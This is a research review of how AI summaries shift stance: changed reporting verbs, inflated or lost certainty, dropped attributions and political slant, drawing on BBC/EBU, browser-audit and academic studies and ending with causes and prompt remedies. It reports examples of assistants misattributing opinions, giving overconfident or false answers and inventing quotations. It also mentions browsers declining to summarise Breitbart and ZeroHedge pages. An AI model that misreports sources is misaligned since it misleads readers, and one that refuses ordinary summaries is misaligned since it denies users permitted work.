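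Specialists summarising research for other specialists draw broad conclusions less often than models do. Peters and Chin-Yee had several models summarise 100 medical articles that experts had already summarised for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain a broad conclusion. The odds that a model's summary contained one were 4.85 times the odds for an expert's summary. Peters and Chin-Yee describe this as "nearly five times more likely", but that exaggerates the difference if broad conclusions are common, because a ratio of odds is then larger than the ratio of probabilities. If half of the experts' summaries contained a broad conclusion, for example, 83 per cent of the models' summaries would, which is 1.7 times as many.

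Whether AI summaries are worse than human ones therefore depends on who writes the human ones. A hospital that replaced expert digests with AI summaries would probably lose accuracy, but it is less clear whether a reader who would otherwise rely on press releases would.

### Opinions that lose their speakers

The evidence on lost attribution is more limited. Hagar and colleagues, who call this loss "attribution drift", ran a small study of answers about the TikTok ban. Their one annotator found some kind of hallucination in 12 of 40 responses, but they did not publish a separate count for attribution drift.

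The study's comparison of tools is weak. NotebookLM, which attaches citations to its answers, had errors in 2 of 15 responses, while ChatGPT and Gemini together had errors in 10 of 25. Hagar and colleagues conclude that the choice of tool matters more than the prompt, but the gap could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.15, Fisher's exact test). The paper is also inconsistent about whether ChatGPT or Gemini produced only ten responses. The error counts add up only if it was ChatGPT.

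*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, is a far larger study of the same problem in news. In it, 271 journalists from 22 broadcasters rated 2,709 answers to questions such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?". The answers were in 14 languages and came from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The assistants searched the web to write their answers, so the results concern question answering more than summarising a given text.

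Two of the ratings concern stance. The first measured whether the answer made clear what was fact, what was opinion and whose opinion it was. The second, editorialisation, measured whether the answer added a judgement that a reader might attribute to the broadcaster, and it covers only the 2,221 answers that used or mentioned the broadcaster's own material.

| Rating | Significant issues | Significant or lesser issues |
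|---|---|---|
| Opinion versus fact | 6% | 24% |
| Editorialisation | 6% | 20% |

Journalists found significant issues with distinguishing opinion from fact in 6 per cent of the answers, and with editorialisation in the same share. According to the published counts, they found at least a lesser problem of each kind in a fifth to a quarter of the answers. The four assistants scored about the same on opinion versus fact, but Gemini had significant issues with editorialisation in 11 per cent of its answers, three times the rate of ChatGPT or Copilot.

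Individual broadcasters found that between 1 and 17 per cent of answers had problems distinguishing opinion from fact. This range suggests that journalists disagree about when a missing attribution is serious. It doesn't show that the assistants are worse in some countries, because each broadcaster rated only about 120 answers, in different languages and with different journalists.

In two examples of attribution loss, Copilot repeated opinions without saying whose they were. It told Czech Radio that NATO membership "provides the best security guarantees in modern history", which was a politician's view from an interview. It explained the American tariffs to Radio-Canada in the White House's words, which several economists had disputed.

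Other answers attributed opinions to the wrong source. Copilot credited the German broadcaster ZDF with an analysis linking climate change to the Los Angeles fires, although the claim came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London. Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among Orbán's critics, when SVT had only reported the criticism. A detector that only checks whether each claim has an attribution would pass both answers, so it would also need to check whether the attribution is correct.

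### Over-confident answers

The journalists also described many answers as over-confident. The study did not score this, but the BBC and EBU list an over-confident tone as an error in the toolkit they published with it.

Several summaries changed how certain a claim was or what kind of doubt applied to it. After the Myanmar earthquake, the United States Geological Survey used a model to estimate a 35 per cent probability of between 10,000 and 100,000 deaths. Gemini reported that the agency had estimated the toll "could exceed 10,000", omitting the probability. Perplexity gave the range but added that the figures "have not been officially confirmed", which presents a forecast as a count awaiting confirmation. A summary can therefore include a hedge and still misdescribe the kind of doubt involved.

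ChatGPT told the Spanish broadcaster RTVE in its own voice that Marine Le Pen's situation "represents a turning point in French politics". Asked in the Finnish broadcaster Yle's version of the test why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini denied that this had happened and suggested that the user was thinking of a film. Gemini's answer is more than a shift in stance because it is false, but a confident tone makes both answers harder for a reader to question.

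Across the main questions and some local ones, the assistants declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 times, or 0.5 per cent, compared with 3 per cent in an earlier BBC study. A BBC journalist complained that Gemini filled gaps with explanation when the accurate answer was "we don't know".

### Signs of improvement

The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, so its own results can be compared over six months. The share of answers with any significant issue fell from 51 to 37 per cent, and the share with a significant issue in distinguishing opinion from fact fell from 12 to 3 per cent. The earlier round had 362 answers and the later one 237, so the second drop is very unlikely to be due to chance.

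Two differences between the rounds complicate the comparison. The earlier round mostly used paid products and the later one used free products, which would normally make the later results worse. But the broadcasters had to agree on the later questions well in advance, so fewer questions were about fast-moving stories, which are hard for assistants. The improvement is probably real, though part of it may come from easier questions.

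These answers date from May and June 2025, and the products have changed since. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the October 2025 figures. The 6 per cent rates are therefore best read as describing free assistants in mid-2025.

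### What is known about reporting verbs

None of these studies counts the reporting verbs in AI summaries against those in the source texts. They therefore give no rate for how often a model changes "said" to "claimed" or "revealed". Their measures would register such changes only in part:

| Study | Lost attribution | "Said" becomes "revealed" | "Said" becomes "claimed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belem and colleagues | Only if the claim sounds more certain | Probably, as an increase in certainty | Probably, as a decrease in certainty |
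| Peters and Chin-Yee | No | No | No |
| Hagar and colleagues | Yes, as examples without a rate | Not as a separate category | Not as a separate category |
| BBC/EBU | Yes, under opinion versus fact | Under editorialisation, if the journalist noticed | Under editorialisation, if the journalist noticed |

The results on certainty give good reason to expect endorsing verbs when a model rewrites science as news, but little basis for predicting how it will report a dispute between a minister and a contractor. The scientific findings in Belem's test are mostly researchers' statements about their own work, with no opponent in the same sentence. A model that writes "discovered" for a scientist might write "said" or "claimed" for a politician.

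The largest gap in the evidence concerns distancing verbs. Models do add them, as in the examples from Zahraei and colleagues where "confirmed" became "claims" or "alleges". But the rate of decreased certainty in Belem's data doesn't separate weaker verbs from other changes, such as an added "may" or a dropped "significantly".

Belem and colleagues have published their data and code, so someone with a table of verb classes could count the verbs in the rewrites and calculate an initial rate for scientific claims. For disputes between named speakers, an evaluator would need source texts that report both sides with "said".

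## Findings on political slant and framing in news summaries

Political news is full of disputes between named speakers, so summaries of it should show whether models report both sides' claims in the same way. Most researchers, however, have measured whether a whole summary leans left or right, or steers readers towards one interpretation of events. A changed reporting verb can contribute to either, but so can an adjective, an omission or the order of the facts.

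### An audit of three browsers

Xia and colleagues compared the slant of 13,777 political news articles with the slant of browsers' summaries of them. The articles came from 15 American outlets, ranging from MSNBC and *The New York Times* to Fox News. Chrome, Edge and Comet each summarised every article in February and March 2026, producing 41,331 summaries. GPT-5.2 labelled the articles and summaries for ideological bias, on a five-point scale from far left to far right, and for their stance towards each main party.

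| Slant of the article | Articles | Summaries with less of that slant |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 2,919 | 28.3% |
| Right-leaning | 2,477 | 33.3% |
| Pro-Democratic | 752 | 34.9% |
| Anti-Democratic | 2,136 | 33.3% |
| Pro-Republican | 835 | 41.2% |
| Anti-Republican | 4,203 | 22.6% |

The browsers added slant much less often than they removed it. Xia and colleagues report that 2.6 per cent of neutral articles gained ideological bias. That seems to be the average of the leftward and rightward rates, because they also report that 94.7 per cent of neutral articles received neutral summaries, which puts the total at about 5.3 per cent. Neutral articles were also more common than slanted ones. The browsers reduced ideological bias in about 5,000 summaries and introduced it in about 1,300, a ratio of nearly four to one, whereas the published averages of 30.8 and 2.6 per cent give a ratio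 of about twelve to one.

Some of the reduction may come from the labelling. When labelling ideological bias, GPT-5.2 was instructed to ignore views that a writer merely quotes or paraphrases. A column that calls a tax cut theft is slanted under this rule. The summary "The columnist argues that the tax cut is theft" keeps that opinion and attributes it correctly, but counts as neutral because it only reports the columnist's view.

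Labelling errors probably add to the effect. In a check on 25 articles and their summaries, GPT-5.2 agreed with a human annotator about ideological bias 80 per cent of the time, roughly as often as two annotators agreed with each other. Because most of the texts in the audit are neutral, if the model wrongly labels an article as slanted, it will often correctly label the summary as neutral, and the summary will appear to have toned the article down.

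The audit also leaves out some of the most partisan material. Xia and colleagues planned to include the websites Breitbart and ZeroHedge but dropped them because the browsers consistently declined to summarise their pages.

### Praise and criticism of each party

The browsers toned down 41.2 per cent of pro-Republican articles but only 22.6 per cent of anti-Republican ones. This gap does not by itself show a bias against Republicans, because it compares praise with criticism. Xia and colleagues read a sample of 20 articles with their summaries and found praise easier to neutralise. Writers often convey praise through positive framing, selective emphasis or one-sided quotation, which a summary can easily leave out, whereas criticism is more often the substance of an article.

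It is fairer to compare praise with praise and criticism with criticism:

| Browser | Pro-Republican | Pro-Democratic | Anti-Republican | Anti-Democratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 53% | 37% | 24% | 37% |
| Chrome | 40% | 38% | 24% | 33% |
| Comet | 31% | 30% | 20% | 30% |

Chrome and Comet toned down praise for the two parties about equally, and only Edge clearly toned down praise for Republicans more. All three toned down criticism of Democrats more than criticism of Republicans, by 9 to 13 percentage points.

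Xia and colleagues trace part of this second gap to articles that praise Republicans and criticise Democrats only in passing. They found that 27 per cent of the anti-Democratic articles were also pro-Republican, while 14 per cent of the anti-Republican articles were also pro-Democratic. This difference in overlap is too small to explain the whole gap, which averages 10.7 points, because the browsers would have to tone down criticism in the mixed articles 82 percentage points more often than in the others (10.7 ÷ 0.13). Other differences between the articles, or a leaning in the browsers, must account for the rest.

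The audit's clearest example of a changed reporting verb comes from Edge. Xia and colleagues read 15 sets of summaries to find out why Edge treated pro-Republican articles differently. Comet wrote that one article "argues that blaming Trump" for something is misleading. Edge wrote that the same article "discusses whether Trump is responsible", though it added that the article called the criticism of him oversimplified. "Discusses whether" turns a claim into an open question and hides part of the writer's answer, but a coder who looks only for distancing and endorsing verbs would miss the change.

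Edge usually introduced its summaries as "clear, concise", but replaced "concise" with "neutral" for 6.6 per cent of pro-Republican articles and 1.9 per cent of pro-Democratic ones. Xia and colleagues conclude that Edge may neutralise pro-Republican content more strongly. Fifteen sets show that the verb change happens, but are too few to establish how often it happens.

The outlet may also influence the summary. Browsers toned down 62 per cent of right-leaning articles in left-leaning outlets, compared with 42 per cent in centrist ones. When the summary of a neutral article was slanted, it tended to lean the same way as the outlet. Of the neutral articles from right-leaning outlets, 9 per cent received right-leaning summaries and 1 per cent received left-leaning ones. The models may have inferred a slant from the outlet's name, or the articles may have had a mild slant that GPT-5.2 missed.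 An evaluator could distinguish between these explanations by presenting the same article under different outlets' names.

### Calmer summaries with weaker hedges

The browsers reduced anger in 56.1 per cent of the summaries of articles that expressed it, and introduced it in 2.3 per cent of the others. They reduced fear less often, in 21.2 per cent of cases, and introduced it more often, in 11.7 per cent.

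Xia and colleagues read 70 articles that expressed no fear but whose three summaries all did. The most common causes were condensed claims and weakened hedging. One MSNBC article discussed the "DOGE dividend checks", payments that Americans had been promised, over 20 paragraphs, with quotations from both sides and detailed arithmetic. The summaries opened with the conclusion that the payments were almost certainly not coming and had never been realistic. This omits the reasoning behind the article's view, though it may describe the view itself fairly.

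A summary can also change who a claim is attributed to without shifting left or right, so a slant score would not detect the change. In an article about planned immigration raids in Chicago, one rights advocate gave the figure of about 200 agents, while local officials said only that they expected raids in several cities. The summary attributed the figure to "rights advocates and local officials", which makes an activist's estimate look official.

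### More framing than in human summaries

Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) found the opposite in *Frame In, Frame Out*. They collected 15,499 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, generated by 27 systems, and checked whether each one was framed, meaning that it presented the event through a particular interpretation, for example by using loaded words, emphasizing details selectively or assigning blame. Many of the larger models, including versions of GPT-4, Claude and LLaMA, framed events more often than the human-written summaries of the same articles did.

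In one of their examples, the human summary reports that sellers in South Africa had passed off donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages, and ends with "a study says". The model's version describes the country as "hit by a growing scandal". It adds an interpretation and drops the study, so it shows attribution loss as well as framing.

Three GPT models labelled the summaries by majority vote. Experts then labelled 320 of them, and Pastorino and Moosavi used the comparison to correct the rates. The experts considered 77.8 per cent of the summaries that the models had labelled framed to be framed, and 16.3 per cent of the others. If the models label 60 per cent of a group as framed, the corrected rate is therefore:

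0.60 × 77.8 + 0.40 × 16.3 = 53 per cent

That is about the published rate for human-written summaries of political news, and nearly all the larger models exceeded that rate. For health and science, the human rate was 31 per cent, and many larger models exceeded that too.

Pastorino and Moosavi applied the same correction to human and model summaries, although all 320 expert-labelled summaries came from models. If the GPT models make different errors on human writing, the comparison between human and model summaries is off by an unknown amount. Fiedler found this problem with shared corrections in tests of exam answers.

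The two studies don't contradict each other, because they differ in almost every respect:

| | Xia and colleagues | Pastorino and Moosavi |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The full article | A human-written sentence |
| What counts | A lean to the left or right, or for or against a party | Any steering towards one interpretation |
| Summaries | As long as the browser makes them | One sentence |
| Articles | 15 American outlets, some partisan | BBC News |
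| Systems | Three browsers in 2026 | 27 mostly older models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4 |

Suppose a newspaper column frames an event heavily, an AI summary of the column does so moderately, and a BBC journalist's single sentence hardly does so at all. Xia and colleagues would record a reduction in framing because they compare the AI summary with the column. Pastorino and Moosavi would record an excess because they compare it with the journalist's sentence. They would also count the phrase "growing scandal" as framing, whereas Xia and colleagues would treat it as ideologically neutral because it favors neither left nor right.

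Framed summaries were also longer, averaging 147 words against 83 for unframed ones. Pastorino and Moosavi give these figures in words, but characters would make more sense for single sentences. Models with extra training on such one-sentence summaries framed events less often than the same models without it, by 8 to 19 percentage points. Some of the excess framing may therefore come from unfamiliarity with the BBC's terse style.

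Of the two comparisons, only the one with the article can show a stance shift.

### Slant scores that never measure the article

Two other studies report a political lean in summaries, but neither measures the articles and the summaries in the same way.

Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2025), in *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral*, took 20,344 articles on abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights. Four models, including LLaMA-7B and PaLM-2, wrote three summaries of each article: one for Democrats, one for Republicans and one without a political instruction. A classifier then tried to tell the default summaries from each partisan set. The polarisation index is

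P = accuracy against the Democratic set − accuracy against the Republican set.

If the classifier separates default summaries from Democratic ones 80 per cent of the time and from Republican ones 84 per cent of the time, P is −4. A negative P means the default summaries resemble the Democratic ones more closely. The average P was negative for all five topics, from −2.05 for LGBTQ+ rights to −3.63 for guns, where the most extreme score was −9.49.

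These differences are small, and something other than bias could explain them. A model told to write for Republicans may produce a caricature, full of phrases such as "traditional values", that any classifier can recognise. The default summaries would then look closer to the Democratic ones even if they matched the articles perfectly. Vijay and colleagues also give a more worrying example, a default summary of a story about hoax shooting calls to schools in New Mexico. It presents the calls as showing an "urgent need for gun control". This is stance injection if the article made no such argument, but the example doesn't include the article.

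In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) studied summaries that combine several articles about the same event. They tested 13 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on 181 news events, each covered by left-wing, centrist and right-wing outlets. The medium-sized models generally offered the best balance across five measures of fairness. Unlike those in the browser audit, the summaries were slightly less neutral in tone than the articles.

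Even when the input contained equal numbers of left, centre and right articles, the centre's share of the output was 4 to 22 per cent, against an expected 33. Huang and colleagues interpret this as a polarising bias in the models. However, they labelled the articles by publisher and the summaries with a classifier. If the classifier rarely assigns the label "centre", balanced summaries would produce the same result. Running the classifier on the articles too would have shown how much of the gap it causes.

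### Is "argued" a neutral verb?

Huang and colleagues also had the largest model in each family choose the fairest of several summaries. The model's instructions list "argued", "stated", "proposed" and "expressed concern" as "neutral verbs".

Only "stated" is neutral in nearly every setting. "Proposed" introduces a plan and doesn't indicate whether a claim is true. "Expressed concern" can weaken what someone said. For example, it understates the position of a senator who called a bill unconstitutional.

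"Argued" suits a disputed forecast, such as a claim that a spending plan will create jobs, but not a measurement, so it belongs on a list of neutral verbs for policy debates but not on a general one. Even in a debate, a model that writes "argued" for one party and "said" for the other may be treating them differently.

The instructions contain an example of this in their model of a good summary, where a Democratic senator "argued" that the larger plan would create jobs, while a Republican "called it excessive spending". Both descriptions are fair, but the Democrat is shown making a case and the Republican only applying a label. The judge weighed five criteria at once, so the results can't show whether the list of verbs affected its choices.

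### Neutralise the news or preserve its perspective

Disagreement about how to handle slant in news summaries predates today's chatbots. In 2022 and 2023, two groups built systems with opposite aims.

In *NeuS*, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2022) aimed to remove slant by training a model to write a neutral headline first and then a neutral summary. They collected 3,564 sets of articles from AllSides, a website that shows how left, centre and right outlets cover the same event and adds a neutral summary by its own experts.

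Lee and colleagues measured framing by taking the words in a summary that did not appear in the expert's version, keeping those that people had rated as clearly pleasant or unpleasant, and adding up those words' ratings for emotional arousal. The source articles scored 10.40 and the best system scored 2.53. Shorter texts tend to score lower because the score is a sum, so it is fairer to compare the best system with an ordinary summariser, which scored 3.32. Two systems built to combine several documents scored 7.51 and 8.61, apparently because they invented slanted material, including quotations in which Donald Trump attacked the "fake news media".

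The measure handles reporting verbs poorly. Swapping "said" for "claimed" would probably not change the score, because both words are fairly unemotional. This matters in one of the study's own examples, where Trump held back military aid to Ukraine. A left-leaning headline ended with "officials say", while a right-leaning one began "Trump administration claims". Lee and colleagues comment on the contrast between "hold" and "stalled" but not on the reporting verbs. The neutral headline from AllSides states that Trump put the aid on hold and doesn't mention the officials. A system that learns from such headlines may learn to drop attribution as it learns to write neutrally.

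*P³SUM* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) argues that a summary should preserve the article author's perspective. The researchers tested six systems and found that the summary's political label differed from the article's in more than half of cases. Their own system starts with random noise and refines the whole summary over 1,000 steps. At each step, a classifier checks whether the draft has the same political leaning as the article and steers it towards that leaning if it doesn't.

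This system kept the article's political label in 54 to 55 per cent of cases on three collections of news, compared with 49 to 54 per cent for the best competitor on each. The improvement is small, and the classifier that steered the summaries also graded them. Human-written summaries did no better than the machines, keeping the label in 39 to 43 per cent of cases. Much of the mismatch is probably classifier error. In one example, the classifier labelled a summary as right-leaning although it only said that Joe Biden had to confront the pandemic, rebuild the economy and address climate change. Liu and colleagues report that telling ordinary models to preserve the author's stance helped some and hurt others.

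Later researchers have pursued both aims. Huang and colleagues describe newer methods that map how events in different articles relate to each other, or generate several summaries and choose the least biased. Their own five measures include the share of neutral sentences, which follows NeuS, and how well a summary preserves the sentiment towards the people it mentions, which is closer to P³SUM. No model family did well on all five, and telling models to be fair hardly affected the sentiment towards individuals.

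The two aims conflict when a source is hostile to someone. Huang's judge had to reward both a neutral tone and the original tone towards each person, but a faithful summary of a hostile article can have both only if it attributes the hostility. Browser summaries already partly neutralise the news in everyday use. Xia and colleagues used each browser's standard summary function, without asking for a milder version.

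### When toning down is a stance shift

Take this sentence from an invented opinion column:

> The governor's reckless plan will not pay for itself, whatever she claims.

| Summary | Slant compared with the column | What happens to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The columnist argues that the governor's plan is reckless and will not pay for itself. | Lower | The reader knows the view and whose it is |
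| The column discusses whether the governor's plan will pay for itself. | Lower | The columnist's answer disappears |
| The governor says that her plan will pay for itself. | Lower | The columnist and the doubt disappear |
| The governor's reckless plan will not pay for itself. | Same | The columnist's opinion becomes the summary's own |

A slant score would rate the first three summaries equally well, although only the first reports the column faithfully. The second and third are stance shifts because they remove a judgement the writer expressed. A score for preserving perspective would instead favour the fourth, which repeats the slant without the attribution.

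Toning down is a stance shift if it changes how far the text supports or doubts a claim, or hides the writer's position on it. Whether that shift is a fault depends on the evaluator's standard and what the user asked for. Removing an angry adjective need not shift the stance, since "the disastrous flood" and "the flood" express equal certainty that there was a flood. Most angry articles received less angry summaries, but that is weak evidence of how the browsers changed the standing of claims.

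Leaving out a side theme, such as criticism of a Democrat at the end of an article praising a Republican, is selection rather than a stance shift, because it doesn't change any claim in the summary.

Xia and colleagues acknowledge that toning down an article's language has a drawback. A journalist's emphasis and choice of words can convey how urgent or important an event is and make the journalist's bias easier to see. Someone who reads only a neutral summary of a partisan article may trust the article more than if they had read it.

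### How opposite shifts cancel out

Scores for a whole document can also hide changes that affect individual speakers. Suppose that a source text reads:

> Senator Reed, a Democrat, said that the bill would lower premiums. Senator Cole, a Republican, said that it would raise them.

An analyst can score each verb in the summary from −1 for distancing to +1 for endorsing. The average shows whether the summary expresses belief or doubt overall. Subtracting Cole's score from Reed's shows which party the summary favours.

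| Verb for Reed | Verb for Cole | Average | Reed minus Cole |
|---|---|---|---|
| said | said | 0 | 0 |
| pointed out | claimed | 0 | +2 |
| claimed | claimed | −1 | 0 |

The summaries in the second and third rows both change both claims, yet each gets a zero on one of the two scores. An evaluator who used only the average would pass the second, although it is as one-sided as these verbs allow. An evaluator who used only the difference between the parties would pass the third, which casts doubt on both senators.

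Opposite slants can also cancel out across a collection. If a model's summaries cast doubt on Reed in one article and Cole in the next, its average lean is zero. The browser audit found shifts in opposite directions on different topics that an overall figure would mix together. Neutral articles on gender and diversity became left-leaning in 14 per cent of summaries and right-leaning in 3 per cent. On Israel and the Middle East, the browsers toned down left-leaning articles more often than right-leaning ones (45 against 33 per cent).

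Xia and colleagues avoid part of the problem by scoring the stance towards each party separately. But when two Republicans disagree, a summary that endorses one and doubts the other could still receive a neutral score for their party.

Huang and colleagues describe a summary that scored as more neutral overall than its source articles but treated one speaker more negatively. The articles covered Rudy Giuliani's defence of Paul Manafort, Trump's former campaign chairman. The share of neutral sentences rose from 38 per cent in the articles to 44 per cent in the summary, while the share of negative sentences about Giuliani rose from 7 to 50 per cent. The articles used "said" and "told" to report his statements, whereas in the summary he "criticises" the judge and "spoke out against" the investigation.

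"Criticises" may be accurate here, since Giuliani did object to the judge's decision, and the sentiment classifier may have confused his hostility with hostility towards him. Huang and colleagues accept that their measures cannot assess individual word choices. With a separate score for each speaker, like those used to calculate the gap in net shift, an evaluator would at least know whose sentences to compare with the source.

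## Finding the cause and reducing the shift

An evaluator who finds that a model changes "said" to "revealed" will usually want to stop it, but a remedy aimed at the wrong cause may achieve nothing. One of the four main possible causes is preference training, in which developers adjust a model towards the kind of answer that people have rated highly.

| Possible cause | What it predicts | What would count against it |
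|---|---|---|
| Pressure to shorten | The shortest summaries lose the most hedges and attributions | Shifts in rewrites as long as the source |
| Genre habits from news and science writing | Shifts grow when the task calls for a genre with bold verbs | Equal shifts in every genre |
| Preference training that rewards confident prose | A model hedges less after this training than before it | The same shifts before and after |
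| The model's own belief about the claim | The model strengthens claims it accepts and doubts claims it rejects | No link between belief and the direction of the shift |

### Shortening and chance

Hedges add words, so a model can shorten a summary by dropping them. The regression by Belem and colleagues supports this, with a coefficient of −0.96 for relative change in length. The coefficient for news style was 0.74 after controlling for length, similarity of meaning and the model used. If this was a logistic regression, as is usual for a yes-or-no outcome, halving a text's length multiplied the odds of inflated certainty by about 1.6, and asking for news style roughly doubled them at any given length.

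Shortening can't fully explain the shift, because news rewrites often sounded more certain even when they were almost the same length as the source. Replacing "said" with "revealed" or "claimed" also makes a sentence longer.

Shortening a text also affects some hedges more than others. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) examined summaries of Japanese YouTube videos about medicine. Compression tended to remove conversational hedges, while formal ones became slightly more common. The loss was larger than the gain, so the summaries expressed less doubt overall. Saving space doesn't explain the added formal hedges, so the model seems to have also been changing speech into a more written style.

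Chance is another possible explanation, because models normally choose each word partly at random. Belem and colleagues tested this with deterministic decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next word. Distortion rose by 9 to 20 per cent, depending on the model, and most of the additional changes made claims sound more certain. Random choice had therefore been reducing the distortion. The most probable wording is often more certain than the source, which suggests that the models learned this tendency in training, but the test doesn't show at which stage.

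### Habits of genre

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini changed certainty much more often in news rewrites than in paraphrases, and the news versions often began with "Scientists have discovered". Genre habits explain both patterns. The models also changed certainty much more often than the journalists in the same collection, so they did more than reproduce the average news story. They may have learned the most typical phrases of science news and used them more consistently than journalists do. That would fit the result with deterministic decoding, but nobody has tested it directly.

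A model can learn such associations from ordinary text, without any preference training. GPT-2, the main model that Patel and Pavlick studied in 2021, was trained only to predict text. Yet replacing words such as "said" with "claimed" in a prompt changed the style and topics of what it wrote next, shifting it towards controversial people and events. The experiment tested how a model responds to these verbs, not how it chooses them for a summary.

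Some distancing verbs may come from the conventions of summary writing. A model may write "claims" because the verb is common in summaries of arguments, even when nothing in the text suggests that the argument is weak. *Thinking Through Signs* (2026) compares two free summarisers with Claude, which was following a method called PEEL that keeps close to the source's language. The free tools always wrote about the author in the third person, with phrases like "the author argues" and "Boisseau claims", whereas Claude wrote in the first person, as the author had. The comparison is small and qualitative, but the explanation is plausible.

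Writing summaries in the first person may not be a good way to reduce the shift. "The author argues" adds little doubt and shows whose view it is. A first-person summary loses that attribution when someone copies it into another document.

Genre also can't explain all of the shift, because every model changed the certainty of more than a third of its scientific paraphrases, which were not meant to be news.

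### Preference training

The evidence that preference training discourages hedges comes mostly from question answering. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) compared three versions of GPT-3: one trained only to predict text, one also trained to follow instructions, and one with preference training as well. The first two used more expressions of doubt than of certainty when answering questions, while the version with preference training used more expressions of certainty.

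The researchers then looked at a reward model, a program that learns from people's ratings and scores a model's answers during training. It gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, those with confident phrases such as "I'm certain it's" 0.82, and hedged ones −1.86. In the human ratings it was trained on, hedges appeared in 5.02 per cent of rejected texts and 4.47 per cent of preferred ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, so the raters didn't favour stated confidence. The reward model penalised hedges heavily, although the raters had only a slight preference against them.

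One of the four collections of ratings consisted of summaries, but the published percentages don't separate it from the rest. A hedge in an answer usually expresses the model's doubt, while a hedge in a summary expresses someone else's. A rater might therefore reasonably mark down an answer for saying "I think it's Nouakchott" and still want a summary to keep the "may" in a ministry's statement.

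Reward models newer than those of 2023 still penalise hedging. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that all the newer models it tested scored a wrong answer higher without a hedge than with one. Their accuracy at recognising correct answers fell by an average of 22.6 per cent when the correct answer expressed uncertainty.

Penalising length during preference training may also teach a model to drop hedges, even when the user sets no word limit. Developers sometimes add such a penalty because reward models tend to favour long answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that the penalty removes hedges in particular, but the study didn't test this.

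Preference training seems to remove emotion from summaries as well. In *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to summarise Reddit posts and news stories, then measured how much the summaries varied in sentiment. The variance was 0.210 before preference training. It fell to between 0.184 and 0.073 with one common method, PPO, and to between 0.168 and 0.141 with another, DPO. The abstract puts the fall under PPO at 30 to 40 per cent, but in these figures it ranges from 12 to 65 per cent, depending on a setting called the KL penalty.

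Krasitskii and colleagues mainly attribute the loss of varied sentiment to the KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving far from its earlier version. This explanation is harder to accept than their finding, because the earlier version had the most varied sentiment and a stronger penalty should have preserved more of it. They found that it preserved less, and they don't resolve the conflict.

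The study measured sentiment, not certainty, so it is only indirect evidence about reporting verbs. If preference training affects these verbs in the same way, it would tend to replace a loaded verb such as "slammed" with "said", which might help explain why browser summaries are calmer than the articles. That effect wouldn't explain a change from "said" to "revealed". The same training could remove both a speaker's "may" and a journalist's anger from one summary, making the claim firmer and the tone milder.

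### The model's own belief

To test whether the models' beliefs explained the shift, Belem and colleagues asked the models whether they supported or opposed each scientific finding and how certain they were. They combined the answers into one score and compared it with how the finding's certainty had changed in the rewrite. The correlation was about −0.1, which is close to zero and slightly negative, whereas an effect of belief would make it positive.

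Zahraei and colleagues did find an effect of belief, but they wrote half of their documents to contradict what models believe, which ordinary research findings rarely do. The two results are consistent if belief matters mainly when a source directly contradicts something the model is confident about. If so, an evaluator should suspect belief when "confirmed" becomes "alleges" in a summary of a document about a discredited theory, but look for another cause when "may" becomes "is" in a summary of a routine study.

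Belem and colleagues suggest that scientific claims changed more than radiology findings because models have seen similar claims before and reuse familiar phrases. A model could do this even with a claim it neither agrees nor disagrees with.

Genre habits are the best-supported cause of inflated certainty in science news, and shortening contributes. Preference training is a plausible cause, but nobody has yet shown that it changes how a model rewrites other people's claims. Researchers could test this by comparing summaries of the same articles from two released versions of an open model, one from before preference training and one from after. Both prompts would include a few worked examples, because the earlier version may not follow instructions.

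### Instructions in the prompt

An instruction is the first remedy to try because it takes only one sentence and needs no access to the model's training. Belem and colleagues first told the models to preserve the meaning, then added an instruction not to hallucinate, and finally added "Preserve the degree of certainty in the original text." The figures are averages across the five models.

| | Paraphrase | News style |
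|---|---|---|
| Certainty changed, original prompt | 50.6% | 64.3% |
| Certainty changed, all three instructions | 40.1% | 41.9% |

The instructions cut the extra distortion in news style, compared with paraphrase, from 13.7 percentage points to 1.8. This would fit with much of it being a habit that the model can suppress when told to. The instructions reduced the distortion common to both tasks much less. Some of what remained is error by the model judge, but after the same correction as before, about a third of the rewrites still count as changed.

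Instructions to preserve meaning and to avoid hallucination reduced the inflation and deflation of certainty by similar proportions. Only the instruction to preserve certainty made the two nearly equal, with 19.4 per cent of paraphrases becoming more certain and about 20.7 per cent less certain. An evaluator who looked only at the average shift would think the problem was solved, even though about two in five paraphrases still misreported how certain the source was. A net shift near zero is therefore a sign that the prompt has failed if the share of paraphrases that change the certainty has hardly fallen.

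Two newer studies help identify the opposite error, in which a cautious prompt produces too much doubt. *Possible or Definite?* (2026), a benchmark for clinical text, separately measures how often a model preserves, weakens, removes or increases doubt. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) points out that a weaker claim isn't necessarily better, because a qualification may add doubt that isn't in the source.

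A prompt can also name the words to keep or avoid. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) gives an instruction to write "the authors suggest" instead of "the study proves" and to avoid "breakthrough" unless the authors use it. Such examples are clearer than "preserve certainty", but a model may copy them too literally. If a source reports a firm result, "the authors suggest" weakens it. For news, the prompt would also need examples about speakers, such as keeping "said" for both sides of a dispute.

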